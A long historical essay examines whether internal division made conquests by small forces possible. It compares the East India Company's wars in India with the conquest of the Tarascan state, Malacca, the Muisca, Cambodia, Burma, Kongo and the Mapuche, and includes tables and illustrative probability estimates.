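On the west coast, Company ships had been seizing Mughal merchant vessels. Early in 1689 Sidi Yaqut Khan, a commander who owed allegiance to the emperor Aurangzeb, landed at Bombay with a force that Epoch Magazine puts at 14,000. Farooqui writes in *When Mughals stopped East India Company's Chittagong invasion, siege on Bombay* that the English held the fort for fifteen months, but many of their soldiers deserted to Yaqut Khan. *The English East India Company at the Height of Mughal Expansion* (Hunt and Stern, 2016) includes a text by John Stevens, who converted to Islam in the besiegers' camp and became Abd-al Allah.

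Aurangzeb let the Company stay. Temple, Oldham and colleagues (1929), in *Indian Antiquary Vol 58*, summarise his orders of 1690, which required the English to repay the merchants they had robbed and to dismiss Sir John Child, the former commander at Bombay, who had already died. They also paid a fine, which Historic UK's *Josiah Child's War* gives as 150,000 rupees. In return they could trade again, and the emperor credited them with 80,000 rupees for their own losses. He had some reason to be lenient, because their blockade had cost the governor of Bengal customs revenue.

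Farooqui adds that Company officials suppressed the news from Bombay and that later histories mention the war only vaguely. Defeats like this one are easy to leave out of a list of European campaigns in Asia, so such lists make conquest look easier than it was.

### What had changed by 1757

| | 1686–1690 | 1756–1757 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent in Bengal | A governor who served the emperor | A ruler whom no emperor would help |
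| Command | Merchants and junior officers | Robert Clive, with officers who had fought for years in the south |
| Weapons | Slow matchlock muskets, with pikemen to keep cavalry off | Flintlocks, bayonets and quick-firing field guns |
| Indian troops | A few hired men | About 2,100 sepoys at Plassey |
| France | No war with the French in India | Repeated fighting since 1746 |
| Local backers | None of any importance | Leading bankers and several of the ruler's commanders |

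Any of these differences could have contributed to the later victory, so the contrast does not show how much division alone mattered. The empire also faced internal conflict in the 1680s. The Marathas, a people of the western Deccan plateau, had been raiding Mughal territory since the 1660s, and Aurangzeb was using most of his strength against enemies in the south. Epoch Magazine calls his war with the Company half-hearted. But in 1689 he could still send a fleet and an army to Bombay, and his governor in Bengal still fought for him. By 1757 the emperor could send neither ships nor troops, and the ruler of Bengal had no help from him.

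The Company adopted a deliberate policy of armed force in the 1680s. History Today therefore rejects the view, generally held by historians, that the British did not consider taking territory in India by force until French attacks in the 1740s and 1750s compelled them to create the army that Clive took to Bengal. Welsch (2010), in *Forging the Conqueror's Sword*, adds that hostility to France can't explain why the first conquests came in Bengal or why they began in 1756. War with France may still explain why the Company had a trained army at Madras, on the south-east coast, but events in Bengal explain why it sent that army north.

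### How provinces became states

Aurangzeb's sons fought for the throne when he died in 1707, and his grandsons fought for it in 1712. Four emperors reigned in 1719. Aurangzeb himself had won the throne in a war of succession between 1657 and 1660. Europeans had no chance to exploit that war, because the Company's garrison at Madras had fallen to 25 men in 1655 and Aurangzeb soon controlled the whole empire. The emperors after 1712 were much weaker, because they depended on the nobles who had put them on the throne.

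Tirthankar Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, divides the states that succeeded the Mughal empire into two groups. Noblemen ruled Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, which were relatively rich and had good access to credit. Military commanders ruled the Maratha lands and, later, Mysore. They had stronger armies but poorer land, so they marched into their neighbours' territory and demanded protection money. The Maratha army that invaded Bengal in 1742 had about 80,000 men, while Bengal's ruler had 25,000.

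In 1739 the Persian ruler Nadir Shah defeated the Mughal emperor, sacked Delhi and took its treasure back to Persia. The invasion left the emperor with even less power over his governors. It was not a conquest by a small force, because Nadir Shah had a large army and did not stay.

The weaker states learned to pay one dangerous neighbour for help against another. Roy calls this a market for protection, and the Company entered it as a new seller. A treaty with the English therefore looked less alarming to these states than it does in hindsight.

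Indian rulers could combine against a common threat. In 1761, at Panipat, north of Delhi, an alliance of Afghans, Rohillas and the ruler of Awadh crushed the Marathas, the power that most of northern India then feared. The Company had controlled Bengal's politics for less than four years and was not yet the obvious danger.

### Armies for hire in the south

In 1746 a French-led force of about a thousand routed a much larger army belonging to the ruler of the Carnatic, the country around Madras. It did so without the help of a local faction, and its victory showed Indian princes what drilled infantry could do.

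They soon wanted such infantry for themselves. When the Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, died in 1748, a son and a grandson claimed his throne. This dispute became entangled with another over the Carnatic. The French supported one claimant in each state and the English supported their rivals. In 1751 Clive took the Carnatic capital, Arcot, with about 200 Europeans and 300 sepoys, then held it through a seven-week siege. By the mid-1750s the English-backed claimant held the Carnatic and owed the Company a great deal of money, while a French-backed claimant ruled Hyderabad.

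Pizarro reached Peru when the war between the brothers was nearly over, but the claimants in southern India were still fighting and offered revenue or land for European troops. Their disputes began without European help, although foreign armies prolonged them. The fighting also trained the officers and sepoys whom the Company would need in Bengal.

### Bengal, 1756–1765

Alivardi Khan, who had ruled Bengal since 1740, died in April 1756 and left the throne to his grandson Siraj ud-Daula, whom an aunt and a cousin opposed. In June, after a quarrel over the Company's fortifications and a fugitive it was sheltering, Siraj attacked Calcutta and took it within days. The succession was already disputed, but the Company had too few soldiers in Bengal to benefit. That changed when Clive arrived from Madras with roughly 2,500 men and retook the city in January 1757.

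Siraj made peace the next month, partly because he feared that the Afghan army that had just plundered Delhi would come east. By then he had alienated much of his own court. Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, agreed to stand aside in battle if the Company would make him ruler, and promised it enormous payments. The Jagat Seths, a banking family that handled much of Bengal's revenue, supported the plot.

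Historians disagree about whether the courtiers or the Company's agents started the plot. Clive received a fortune from Mir Jafar and later had to defend it before Parliament, so he had a motive to describe the plot as something Bengal's own leaders had wanted. But the resentment that made it possible existed before he arrived. Siraj's cousin had challenged him openly, and Siraj killed him in battle in October 1756, while Clive was still at sea.

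The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Roy puts the Company's force at 3,000 men and Siraj's at 50,000, including 15,000 cavalry. Stavorinus, a Dutch traveller, put the Bengal army at 68,000 and counted 900 Europeans among the Company's 3,000. Most of Siraj's men served under commanders who had joined the plot, and perhaps 12,000 of his army fought. Clive lost fewer than twenty Englishmen.

The formula x²/(x² + y²), which gives an invader's chance of victory from the strengths of the two sides, provides a rough estimate of how much the plot helped Clive. If each of his men was as strong as three opponents, which is a generous assumption, his chance of winning would have been about 3 per cent against all 50,000 and 36 per cent against 12,000. The neutrality of enemy troops helps a very weak invader little, but Clive's force was strong enough to gain a great deal from it.

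William Dalrymple, who wrote *The Anarchy* (2019), called the support of Indian financiers, including the Jagat Seths and bankers in Benares, Patna and Allahabad, a major reason for the Company's success in an interview reported by Counterview (2019). Roy is more sceptical, because Indian rulers borrowed from the same bankers and relations between bankers and the Company were often distrustful. He also thinks that lenders favoured whichever state looked stable, so their support was partly a result of success. This last objection fits the later wars better than Plassey, where the Jagat Seths took sides before the outcome was known.

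Mir Jafar could not pay what he had promised, and the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim tried to rebuild the army and collect more tax, then went to war with the Company in 1763. After several defeats he fled to Awadh, whose ruler joined him along with the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. The Company defeated them at Buxar in October 1764.

| Battle | Company's army | Europeans in it | Opposing army |
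|---|---|---|---|
| Plassey, 1757 | 3,000 | About 900 | 50,000 to 68,000, most of whom did not fight |
| Buxar, 1764 | About 7,000 | Fewer than 900 | About 40,000 |

Buxar is better evidence of the Company's military superiority than Plassey, because three rulers had combined against it and most of their army did fight. But the alliance was weak. The ruler of Awadh had turned on Mir Qasim just before the battle, and the Mughal emperor made his own terms with the Company soon after it. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal.

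### Two Maratha successions

The Peshwa was the hereditary chief minister who led the Maratha states from Poona, near Bombay. After assassins killed one Peshwa in 1773, his uncle Raghunathrao claimed the office, but ministers in Poona supported the dead man's infant son. In the 1775 treaty of Surat, the Company's government in Bombay agreed to supply Raghunathrao with 2,500 troops in return for territory.

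This was the kind of opening that had won Bengal. The Company's government in Calcutta rejected the treaty, but Bombay's officials tried again. In January 1779 the Maratha chief Mahadji Scindia surrounded their army near Poona and forced it to surrender, according to Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*. The Company abandoned its claimant when the war ended in 1782. A disputed succession and a willing pretender had not been enough to beat a strong army whose commanders stayed united.

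Raghunathrao's son, Baji Rao II, became Peshwa in 1796. In October 1802 another Maratha chief, Yashwantrao Holkar, drove him out of Poona. Baji Rao fled to the coast and signed the treaty of Bassein, under which the Company would restore him and keep about 6,000 sepoys in his territory at his expense. In 1803 the Company defeated two of the other leading chiefs while Holkar stayed out of the war. He fought it the following year, after his potential allies had lost.

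The Company was far richer in 1803 than in 1775, and this time Calcutta supported the war. Maratha armies had also become harder to command. According to Roy, Scindia's forces lost cohesion after he died in 1794 and his French-trained general, Benoît de Boigne, left. The next general, Pierre Cuillier-Perron, lacked the confidence of his ruler and many of his officers. Succession therefore both gave the Company a Peshwa to restore and weakened the armies that opposed it.

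### Were the Company's allies short-sighted?

Many Indian rulers fought beside the Company against states that might have helped to stop it. Historians have usually blamed myopia, the rulers' failure to see the long-term danger. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, reject this explanation for the Third Mysore War of 1790–1792, when the Marathas and Hyderabad joined the Company against Tipu Sultan of Mysore. They base their case on the negotiations before the war.

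*Commitment and Conquest* (Oak and Swamy 2009) argues that military strength was a mixed blessing for the Company because, as with any strong state, it could have driven others into a coalition against it. To win allies, the Company had to convince Indian rulers that it would not attack them next. Indian rulers had the same difficulty convincing each other, but Oak and Swamy argue that the Company's promises were more credible.

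Part of their explanation is Pitt's India Act of 1784, which declared that conquest in India was against Britain's wishes and honour. It forbade the governor-general to start a war, or make a treaty for one, except to defend British territory or allies from attack. No parliament could bind a Maratha minister or a Nizam in this way. On this account, the Act changed how the Company behaved, and neighbouring states noticed the change.

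The argument assumes that the allies looked ahead, knew how the Company was behaving, and expected its restraint to last. An example with invented numbers shows why restraint matters. Suppose a ruler values a share of Mysore at 30 and his own state at 100. He should join the Company only if joining adds less than 30 percentage points to the risk that he will later lose everything. If he thinks it adds 40 points, he should stay out, and if an Act of Parliament lowers the added risk to 20, he should join. Only the added risk matters, so if the Company could defeat Mysore without him, staying out would protect him very little.

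The start and the settlement of the Third Mysore War both fit the argument. Tipu invaded Travancore, a small state under the Company's protection, on 29 December 1789, and the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, declared war a month later, according to FIBIS's *3rd Mysore War*. In the 1792 settlement, Tipu gave up half his territory, and the Company divided it equally with its two allies, as it had promised.

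But the Act restrained Cornwallis and his predecessor only loosely, if at all. *History of Tipu Sultan* notes that Cornwallis tried to form the same coalition in October 1787, more than two years before the attack on Travancore. His predecessor had offered the Marathas and Hyderabad help against Mysore in 1786. The Act also cannot explain why the Company found Indian allies before 1784, as in its first war with Mysore in the 1760s.

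Mutual hostility explains some of those alliances without reference to Parliament. The Marathas and Hyderabad had been at war with Tipu until 1787, so they had a recent enemy to consider as well as a potential one. In 1783 the French commander Bussy wondered whether France could unite the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore against the English. Gandhi writes in *Modern South India* that the Indian rulers were not interested. Three years earlier, however, these powers had agreed to fight the Company together. That coalition broke up when the Company made separate bargains with some of its members, so in 1783 they had good reason to distrust another one.

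In the 2010 version of *Commitment and Conquest*, Oak and Swamy called military strength and mutual distrust correct but incomplete explanations, and argued that the Company also needed credible, if imperfect, promises. This more modest claim is easier to accept than the idea that the Act was decisive.

The allies' later history shows how limited the guarantee was. When the Marathas attacked Hyderabad in 1795, the Company stayed neutral. The Act gave it a reason to do so, since it made the Company less likely to defend its allies as well as less likely to attack them. Lord Wellesley, who arrived as governor-general in 1798, interpreted the law much more freely. In 1800 the Nizam handed over everything he had gained from Mysore to pay for Company troops in his territory. The Marathas lost their independence in 1818.

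Even so, the Nizam's choice does not look foolish. His dynasty kept Hyderabad until 1948, while Tipu, who resisted, lost his kingdom and his life in 1799. The Marathas' choice did them more harm. They were the strongest Indian power in 1790, and they helped to destroy the state best able to fight beside them later.

### Collapse or consolidation

Indian nationalists and British imperialists long agreed that eighteenth-century India had disintegrated. Jawaharlal Nehru wrote in 1946 that organised power had broken down and left India open to adventurers. Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* partly revives this view in its title and its scenes of plunder, but the bankers and courts it describes still worked well enough to finance a conquest.

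From the 1980s, historians such as Muzaffar Alam, Christopher Bayly and Peter Marshall instead described a century in which power moved from Delhi to the provinces, where landlords, merchants, bankers and officials grew richer and the new rulers depended on them to collect taxes. In their view, the Company took over working states and at first governed much as they had. The bankers' wealth could weaken a ruler, since their interests were often closer to the Company's than to his.

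Roy objects that the states' finances got worse. He estimates that the states of India together collected about £38 million a year around 1707 and £22–29 million in 1800, including what went to the Company. He doubts that trade could flourish where governments were shrinking and had little money left for anything but war. In a later book, according to Open's review *Nationalist tropes and imperial assumptions miss the Raj’s real economic impact*, he argues that the Mughal economy was in deep decline well before the Company dominated it.

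Tax receipts are a doubtful measure of prosperity, however. If provincial landlords kept more of what peasants paid, the state would get poorer while the landlords got richer, which is close to what Alam and Bayly described. In Roy's own account of Bengal, the reverse happened. The Company raised its revenue from about £2 million to more than £5 million in 25 years entirely by taking more from landlords, while the land produced no more than before. So his figures are good evidence that Indian rulers were losing control of money, but weaker evidence that their countries were becoming poor.

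Losing control of money is what matters for the claim about division. The older view implies that the Company filled a power vacuum. If the regional states were viable, as later historians thought, the Company needed people inside them who would change sides, and it found them in Bengal.

### Revenue, soldiers and the limits of European superiority

The Company kept accounts for Parliament. Few of the Indian states' accounts survive, and those that do are hard to read, so Roy's figures for the Indian side are rough.

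| Annual revenue, £ million | 1764 | 1800 | 1818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company territories | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| The Peshwa | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |

Roy's figures suggest that Indian states were willing to spend on their armies but had less to spend than the Company, whereas Philip Hoffman argued that they spent too little. The Peshwa's government put about 80 per cent of its revenue into the army around 1780, and the Company's three provinces together spent 81 per cent in 1796–1797. But Bengal, which the Company held, yielded £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against about £33 in the Peshwa's lands in 1800, and the Company was better at collecting revenue.

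Indian rulers usually paid commanders with rights to land or taxes, so a long war left the treasury with less income for the next one. After 1793 the Company recognised Bengal's landlords as owners and auctioned the estates of those who did not pay their land tax. Roy thinks foreigners could do this more easily because they had no military families of their own to reward.

Steady revenue allowed the Company to borrow. Its interest-bearing debt grew from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809, and the Company raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India. The money paid for regular troops, many of them high-caste peasants from Awadh and Benares. The Company's army grew from 3,000 at Plassey to a standing force of 153,000 by 1808. Conquest came after the Company gained new income and recruits, as Paul MacDonald's theory of local ties would predict.

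The East India Company made its conquests in India without a lasting lead in weapons. Outlook India reports that Indian rulers hired European officers and cast their own cannon, which alarmed the Company's directors in London so much that they told officials in Bengal to discourage it. In 1780 Haidar Ali of Mysore and his son Tipu surrounded and destroyed a Company force of 3,800 at Pollilur. J. C. Sharman argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military advantage over the large Asian powers in this period and depended on local allies. He and Andrew Phillips then wrote *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), a study of trading companies that also acted as states.

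Sharman's argument fits the 1680s and the wars of 1779 and 1780. It is harder to apply to Arcot or Buxar, where small, well-drilled armies beat much larger ones. Drill and field artillery gave the Company an advantage in the 1750s and 1760s, before its rivals copied them. By the time its rivals had caught up, the Company could afford more regular soldiers than they could.

### Is this a small-force conquest?

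Plassey and Buxar fit the definition only if sepoys count as local allies. Plassey then clearly qualifies, since the 900 Europeans there were less than 2 per cent of the size of Siraj's army. At Buxar the figure was about 2 per cent. If sepoys count as the Company's own men, its force was 6 per cent of the size of the opposing army at Plassey and more than 17 per cent at Buxar.

There are arguments for counting sepoys as part of the Company's force. The Tlaxcalans had their own government and could go home, as most of them did in the summer of 1521. Sepoys served under British officers, for regular pay, in an army that no Indian ruler controlled, so they were much more like employees than allies. Counting them makes the Company's force look less tiny, but the Company depended on Indians just as much.

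The length of the conquest causes a bigger problem. After 1765 the Company was part of Indian politics, collecting Bengal's taxes in the emperor's name and making alliances like any other successor state. The historian Edward Thompson writes that by 1800 India had only two great powers, the British and the Marathas. Their last two wars were between large states, one of them foreign-owned.

India therefore supports the claim about division less strongly than it appears to from a map of 1818. The Company's conquest of Bengal between 1757 and 1765 is the only clear case of conquest by a small force, and the Company had help from inside the state. It won most of its later victories differently, as a rich state that defeated its neighbours one at a time.

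Of these states, Mysore came closest to being united. Roy notes that its leadership was not divided, and Tipu had succeeded his father without a war of succession. Thompson judged that Tipu and his father came nearer to ruining the Company than any other Indian enemy. The Company took Tipu's capital only in 1799, in its fourth war with Mysore, and troops from Hyderabad helped to storm it. Stories later spread that Tipu's own officers had betrayed him, but *Tales of Treachery* (Brittlebank, 2003) traces them to rumour. Mysore fell because its neighbours had joined a much larger Company, which is enough to explain the defeat without any quarrel inside the kingdom.

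## Comparisons with other states, divided and undivided

Mexico, Peru and Bengal were all divided before small forces conquered them. But studying only conquered states means choosing cases by their outcome and leaving out the divided states that drove their invaders off.

This objection is sound against the claim that division was sufficient for conquest, but not against the claim that it was necessary, as Dion explains in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), a translation of a 1998 article. If small forces can conquer only divided states, every state they conquered must have been divided, so the conquests are the right cases to check, and a divided state that held out does not count against the claim.

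Dion also warns against choosing cases by their supposed cause. His example is Theda Skocpol's book on social revolutions, which he reads as claiming that they happen only where the state is in crisis. She came to the French Revolution by reading about European political development. That literature stresses such crises, so it may have led her to choose revolutions that fitted the claim. The three conquests have a similar problem, because people who want to show that division mattered choose Mexico for its Tlaxcalans and Peru for its warring brothers. A fair sample would be drawn at random from all conquests by small forces, including the obscure ones.

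Division is also easier to see after a defeat. Historians look for divisions in a fallen empire, and its former subjects have reasons to claim that they always hated it. If the Mexica had killed Cortés in June 1520, few people would now have heard of Chalco's complaints about tribute. Suppose that 90 per cent of both conquered and surviving empires had resentful subjects, but that historians noticed the resentment in 95 per cent of the conquered cases and only 55 per cent of the others. They would report resentment in 86 per cent of conquered empires and 50 per cent of survivors, although the true rates were the same.

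### How much three cases can prove

Even with perfect records, finding a common condition in a conquered state is weak evidence that conquest depends on it. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90 per cent of empires have resentful subjects at any given time. If conquest requires resentment, all conquered empires will have it, and if resentment is irrelevant, 90 per cent of them will. Finding it in one conquered empire therefore favours the first hypothesis over the second by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11, and finding it in three independent cases favours it by at most 1.37.

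Succession wars are rarer, so finding one in a conquered empire is stronger evidence for the claim. If they occupy 15 per cent of years, which is within the range estimated from the Inca dates, finding one favours the claim by a factor of up to 6.7.

| How often the condition is present anyway | Factor from one case | Factor from three cases | Belief after three cases, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
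| 90% of the time | 1.11 | 1.37 | 58% |
| 50% of the time | 2 | 8 | 89% |
| 15% of the time | 6.7 | 296 | 99.7% |

Dion did the same calculation to find how many cases in a row a researcher needs. A researcher who starts out 50 per cent sure and wants to be 95 per cent sure needs five cases if the condition is present half the time, but nearly thirty if it is present 90 per cent of the time. There may not be thirty independent conquests by small forces. Even the three famous ones were not fully independent, because the men who invaded Peru knew what Cortés had done in Mexico.

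The well-supported version of the claim, that a succession war is necessary, is false. Peru had one, but Tenochtitlan did not when Cortés landed. Widening the claim to cover any kind of division makes it fit Mexico too, but weakens the evidence for it. If 90 per cent of empires have resentful subjects, 15 per cent are in a succession war and 30 per cent are breaking up, and these conditions are unrelated, then 94 per cent of empires are divided in some way. Finding some division in a conquered empire is then only 1.06 times as likely if the claim is true as if division makes no difference.

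The factor of 6.7 for Peru also does not show that a succession war was necessary, even there. It only compares necessity with the idea that succession wars make no difference. If such a war instead made conquest five times as likely, about 47 per cent of conquests would happen during one, and the Peruvian case would favour necessity over this more modest claim by only about two to one.

The political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz separated two questions in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000). A researcher should ask whether the condition was present whenever the outcome occurred, and then whether it was also present nearly everywhere else, which would make it trivial. According to *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, an article on a method for comparing cases by the conditions they share, applied studies often find conditions that pass the test of necessity but are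 trivial.

Divided states that held out are useful for this check because they show how common division was. The Tarascan state and Malacca matter because they are two of the better candidates for a united state that fell to a small force.

### The Tarascan state

The Tarascans ruled almost 75,000 square kilometres to the west of the Aztecs, their old enemies. Their state may have been the most strongly centralised in Mesoamerica at the time, according to the archaeologist Eduardo Williams in *Prehispanic West México*. It submitted in 1522 to Cristóbal de Olid, who came with about 200 Spaniards and many Mexican allies.

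The most detailed account is in Alcalá (2018), *Relaciones de Michoacán*, an edition of a text that a Franciscan friar compiled around 1540. The friar's informant for these events was don Pedro Cuinierángari, a Tarascan noble who took part in them and later governed the province under the Spaniards.

Don Pedro said that ten Mexica envoys came to ask the Tarascan king, Zuangua, for help against the Spaniards. He names Moctezuma as the sender, but the envoys described the battle of June 1520, so Cuitlahuac more likely sent them. Zuangua suspected a trick to lure his army to its death. He sent interpreters to look, and the Mexica took them up a hill near Texcoco, showed them the plain where the enemy was, and proposed that the two armies attack from different sides. Zuangua still refused. He thought the Mexica might sell his men to the strangers, and said that each people should die in its own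 place.

Williams gives a different reason, that the king had heard about Spanish horses and guns and thought resistance useless. Both motives may have mattered, but in don Pedro's version Zuangua still talked of fighting the newcomers if they came. This is a clear case of a neighbour who failed to balance against the strangers because he feared a local rival, not because he thought them harmless.

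Smallpox then killed Zuangua and many of his lords and priests. When more Mexica envoys arrived, the Tarascans sacrificed them, explaining that they must deliver their message to the dead king. Zuangua's eldest son, Tzintzicha, took the throne reluctantly. A noble named Timas told him that his brothers were sleeping with his wives and plotting to replace him. Tzintzicha had his brothers killed and later wept over it.

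In July 1522 news came that Olid had reached the border town of Taximaroa. The king, Tzintzicha, ordered a general mobilisation and sent don Pedro to raise troops there, but the Spaniards captured him. Olid sent him back with a promise that the Spaniards meant no harm. On the way home don Pedro met two Tarascan forces of 8,000 men each and told them to disperse. At the capital he found Timas and others urging the king to drown himself in the lake with copper tied to his back. Don Pedro believed they wanted the throne. The king escaped at night through a hole in his palace wall, and his lords let the Spaniards into the city after a brief show of force outside it. The Spaniards executed Tzintzicha in 1530.

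Historians do find division here, and Williams thinks fighting between the king and his chiefs partly explains the surrender. But the evidence for a plot is weak. Don Pedro had sent 16,000 soldiers home and done well under the conquerors, so it suited him to portray those who objected as traitors. In Don Pedro's own account, Timas asked the king whether his ancestors had been anyone's slaves. Timas may have led a party that preferred death to surrender, and nearly every invaded state has some dispute of that kind.

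The killing of the king's brothers is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on the king whom don Pedro served. It happened after the Spaniards had reached Mexico and their smallpox had killed Zuangua. There is little sign that subject peoples joined Olid, although the Tarascans sacrificed 800 captives for fear that the captives would join him.

The Tarascan state is a fairly good example of a state with no serious split before the Spaniards arrived in the region, but the Spaniards did not defeat it with a small force alone. Olid had Mexican allies, and the Tarascans were afraid because they knew what had happened to Tenochtitlan. Both the allies and the fear resulted from the earlier conquest, so division in central Mexico also helped bring down the Tarascan state.

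### Malacca

Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, a wealthy port on the Malay Peninsula, in August 1511. In his letters, he put his force at 700 Portuguese and 300 men from the Malabar coast of India, while the Florentine merchant Giovanni da Empoli wrote of 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries. Sultan Mahmud Shah reportedly had 20,000 men, but Albuquerque told his king that only 4,000 were fit for battle. The Portuguese therefore numbered between 3.5 and 7.5 per cent of the sultan's reported force, and between 18 and 38 per cent of the men fit for battle. Malacca barely counts as a small-force conquest if all 20,000 defenders are included, and does not count if only the 4,000 are.

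Most of the sultan of Malacca's vassals obeyed his call for troops. Only Kampar, on Sumatra, is known to have broken away, and it gave the Portuguese a base. There was no succession war, but escaped Portuguese prisoners told Albuquerque that the city was divided and that the sultan's chief minister had recently been killed. The sultan's admiral also seems to have taken his ships to Singapore and stayed out of the fighting.

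The deepest split was among the foreign merchants. Gujarati Muslims had the most to fear from Portuguese competition, so they paid for mercenaries and helped fortify the town. A Hindu merchant passed letters from Portuguese prisoners to Albuquerque, and Chinese captains lent him barges for the landing. World History Encyclopedia's *Portuguese Malacca* adds that Hindu merchants from India's Coromandel coast helped the attackers because they wanted more of the region's trade.

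None of this is tributary resentment, succession war or fragmentation. Adding "quarrels among merchants" to the list would save the claim that division is necessary, but almost any large port has such quarrels. The help was also useful but not decisive. Albuquerque's men stormed the bridge in the middle of the city, withdrew because they were short of supplies, then stormed it again two weeks later and stayed. They had steel armour, long pikes and about 400 guns, and the town had no permanent walls.

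The best explanation for Albuquerque's victory at Malacca is that he needed only to take the port and did not try to govern the rest of the sultanate. His ships let him choose when to attack and retreat when he had to, and the city depended on food imported by sea. Mahmud Shah escaped with his court, and his family was still fighting the Portuguese from Johor, farther south, in 1535. Malacca is therefore good evidence that a small naval force can seize a port that is not already seriously divided, but not that such a force could take over a large inland state.

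### A divided country that fell

The Muisca lived in the highlands around what is now Bogotá. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada left the Caribbean coast in 1536 with several hundred men, lost most of them to hunger and disease, and reached the Muisca the next year with fewer than 200. Two leading Muisca rulers, the zipa of Bogotá and the zaque of Tunja, were already rivals. Quesada's men attacked them separately within a few months, and neither ruler rescued the other. The zipa's successor then fought beside the Spaniards against the Panche, a hostile people to the west. The Spaniards later tortured him to death in their search for gold.

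The Muisca case fits the claim as well as Mexico does, though some historians think the Muisca had many independent chiefs and that Spanish writers exaggerated the two "kingdoms". If so, the country was even more divided, but it had no large state for a small force to overthrow.

### Divided countries that did not fall

Portugal never tried to conquer Japan, although the country looked vulnerable. When Portuguese traders first arrived in 1543, regional lords had been fighting each other for more than two generations. Some lords converted to Christianity to attract Portuguese ships, and in 1580 one of them gave the Jesuits control of the port of Nagasaki. In the 1580s Gaspar Coelho, who headed the Jesuit mission in Japan, wanted troops from Manila to support Christian lords but did not get them. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was completing the unification of the country, then took Nagasaki back.

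Nobody attempted a conquest of divided Japan, so the case cannot disprove the claim that division is sufficient. But it suggests why an outsider might not try. The wars had produced lords with large, experienced armies, and Japanese smiths were soon copying Portuguese guns. Lords who could make or buy foreign weapons had no need to share power with the foreigners who brought them.

Adventurers attempted a conquest in Cambodia. A Siamese army took the capital in 1594, the king fled and a rival seized the throne. Blas Ruiz, a Spaniard, and Diogo Veloso, a Portuguese who had served the old king, returned from Manila with a small expedition. In 1596 a few dozen of its men attacked the palace at night and killed the usurper. The next year Ruiz and Veloso helped put a son of the old king on the throne, and he rewarded them with provinces to govern.

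Up to this point the story resembles Pizarro's. But two other groups of foreigners in Cambodia, the Malays and the Chams, also had troops and influence at court, and in 1599 they killed Ruiz, Veloso and nearly all of their companions. Manila was too far away to send help in time. The succession war that let a tiny Iberian force choose a king also gave it several competitors.

Filipe de Brito, a Portuguese mercenary, lasted longer in Burma. In 1599 two neighbouring powers, Arakan and Toungoo, destroyed Pegu, the capital of an empire that was already breaking up. De Brito was serving the king of Arakan, who put him in charge of the port of Syriam. He fortified it, turned against the king and won the backing of the Portuguese viceroy at Goa. For about thirteen years he taxed trade and made alliances like any other local ruler. Then Anaukpetlun, a king who was reuniting the empire, besieged Syriam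 and had him impaled in 1613.

Division in Burma gave de Brito his foothold, and he lost it when the country was reunited. The East India Company was in a similar position after Plassey, but it had the revenue of Bengal, one of the richest provinces in India, which paid for far more soldiers than the customs of de Brito's port. No Indian ruler reunited the Mughal lands before the Company had built a correspondingly large army.

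The Portuguese fared worst in Kongo, in west-central Africa. In 1665 a mostly African army from their colony of Angola killed King António at the battle of Mbwila. Rival branches of the royal family then fought over the throne for more than forty years. In 1670 the governor of Angola sent an army to support one claimant. It marched into Soyo, a coastal province that had become practically independent, and Soyo's soldiers destroyed it at Kitombo. Kongo kept its independence from Portugal into the nineteenth century, although civil war ruined its capital.

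Kongo is the clearest evidence that division was not sufficient for conquest. The invaders had a succession war to exploit, a willing claimant, local troops and a neighbouring base, and they still lost. Their victory in 1665 had helped cause the division, but it was real by the time of the second invasion. Soyo had traded with the Dutch for decades and had its own guns. Like Japan, Kongo was divided but still contained a strong army.

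### Peoples without one ruler

The Mapuche of southern Chile had no king. Families and local groups followed their own leaders and chose war chiefs for particular campaigns. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, founded several towns in their territory from 1550. The Mapuche killed him in battle in 1553. Another Spanish governor died fighting them in 1598, and within a few years they had destroyed every Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío river. Spain recognised the river as a frontier in 1641. The republic of Chile conquered the area only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

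This supports John Elliott's view that looser societies held out longer. Some Mapuche fought for the Spaniards, so the invaders had local allies here too. But the Mapuche had no central ruler like Atahualpa whom the Spaniards could capture, and a chief who made peace could bind only his own people.

Other explanations are possible. The Mapuche had little gold or stored food compared with the Incas, they lived in wet forests, and they learned to fight on horseback within a generation. Inca armies much larger than Valdivia's had also stopped short of this territory. If large armies failed there too, the Mapuche were hard for a force of any size to conquer.

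The Itza Maya of northern Guatemala fit the argument less well. Cortés passed through their territory in 1525, but Spaniards did not take their island capital, Nojpetén, until 1697. The Itza had a king, who shared power with a high priest and other lords. Distance and forest probably protected them more than their form of government did. By the 1690s the king was negotiating to submit to Spain, rival leaders opposed him, and the Itza were at odds with a neighbouring Maya group, the Kowoj. They were badly split when they fell, but Spanish pressure had caused part of that split, which makes it hard to count as prior division.

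Both cases show why "division" is a misleading word for a society that was never united. Machiavelli's discontented baron can let an invader into a kingdom only where a kingdom already exists.

### The cases together

| Case | Kind of division | Before or after the invaders arrived | Was conquest attempted? | Outcome | Confidence in the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarascan state, 1522–1530 | Killings in the royal family, quarrel over surrender | After Spaniards reached Mexico, partly before Olid's march | Yes | Fell with almost no fighting | Low |
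| Malacca, 1511 | Rival merchants, killing at court, one rebel vassal | Mostly before the attack | Yes, but only of the port | City fell, dynasty survived | Low |
| Muisca, 1537 | Rival rulers | Before | Yes | Fell | Medium |
| Japan, 1543–1590 | Civil wars between regional lords | Before | No | No test | High |
| Cambodia, 1596–1599 | Succession war and Siamese invasion | Before | Yes, through a client king | Early success, then failure | Medium |
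| Lower Burma, 1599–1613 | Fragmentation | Before | Yes, of a port and its surroundings | Held for about 13 years, then lost | Medium |
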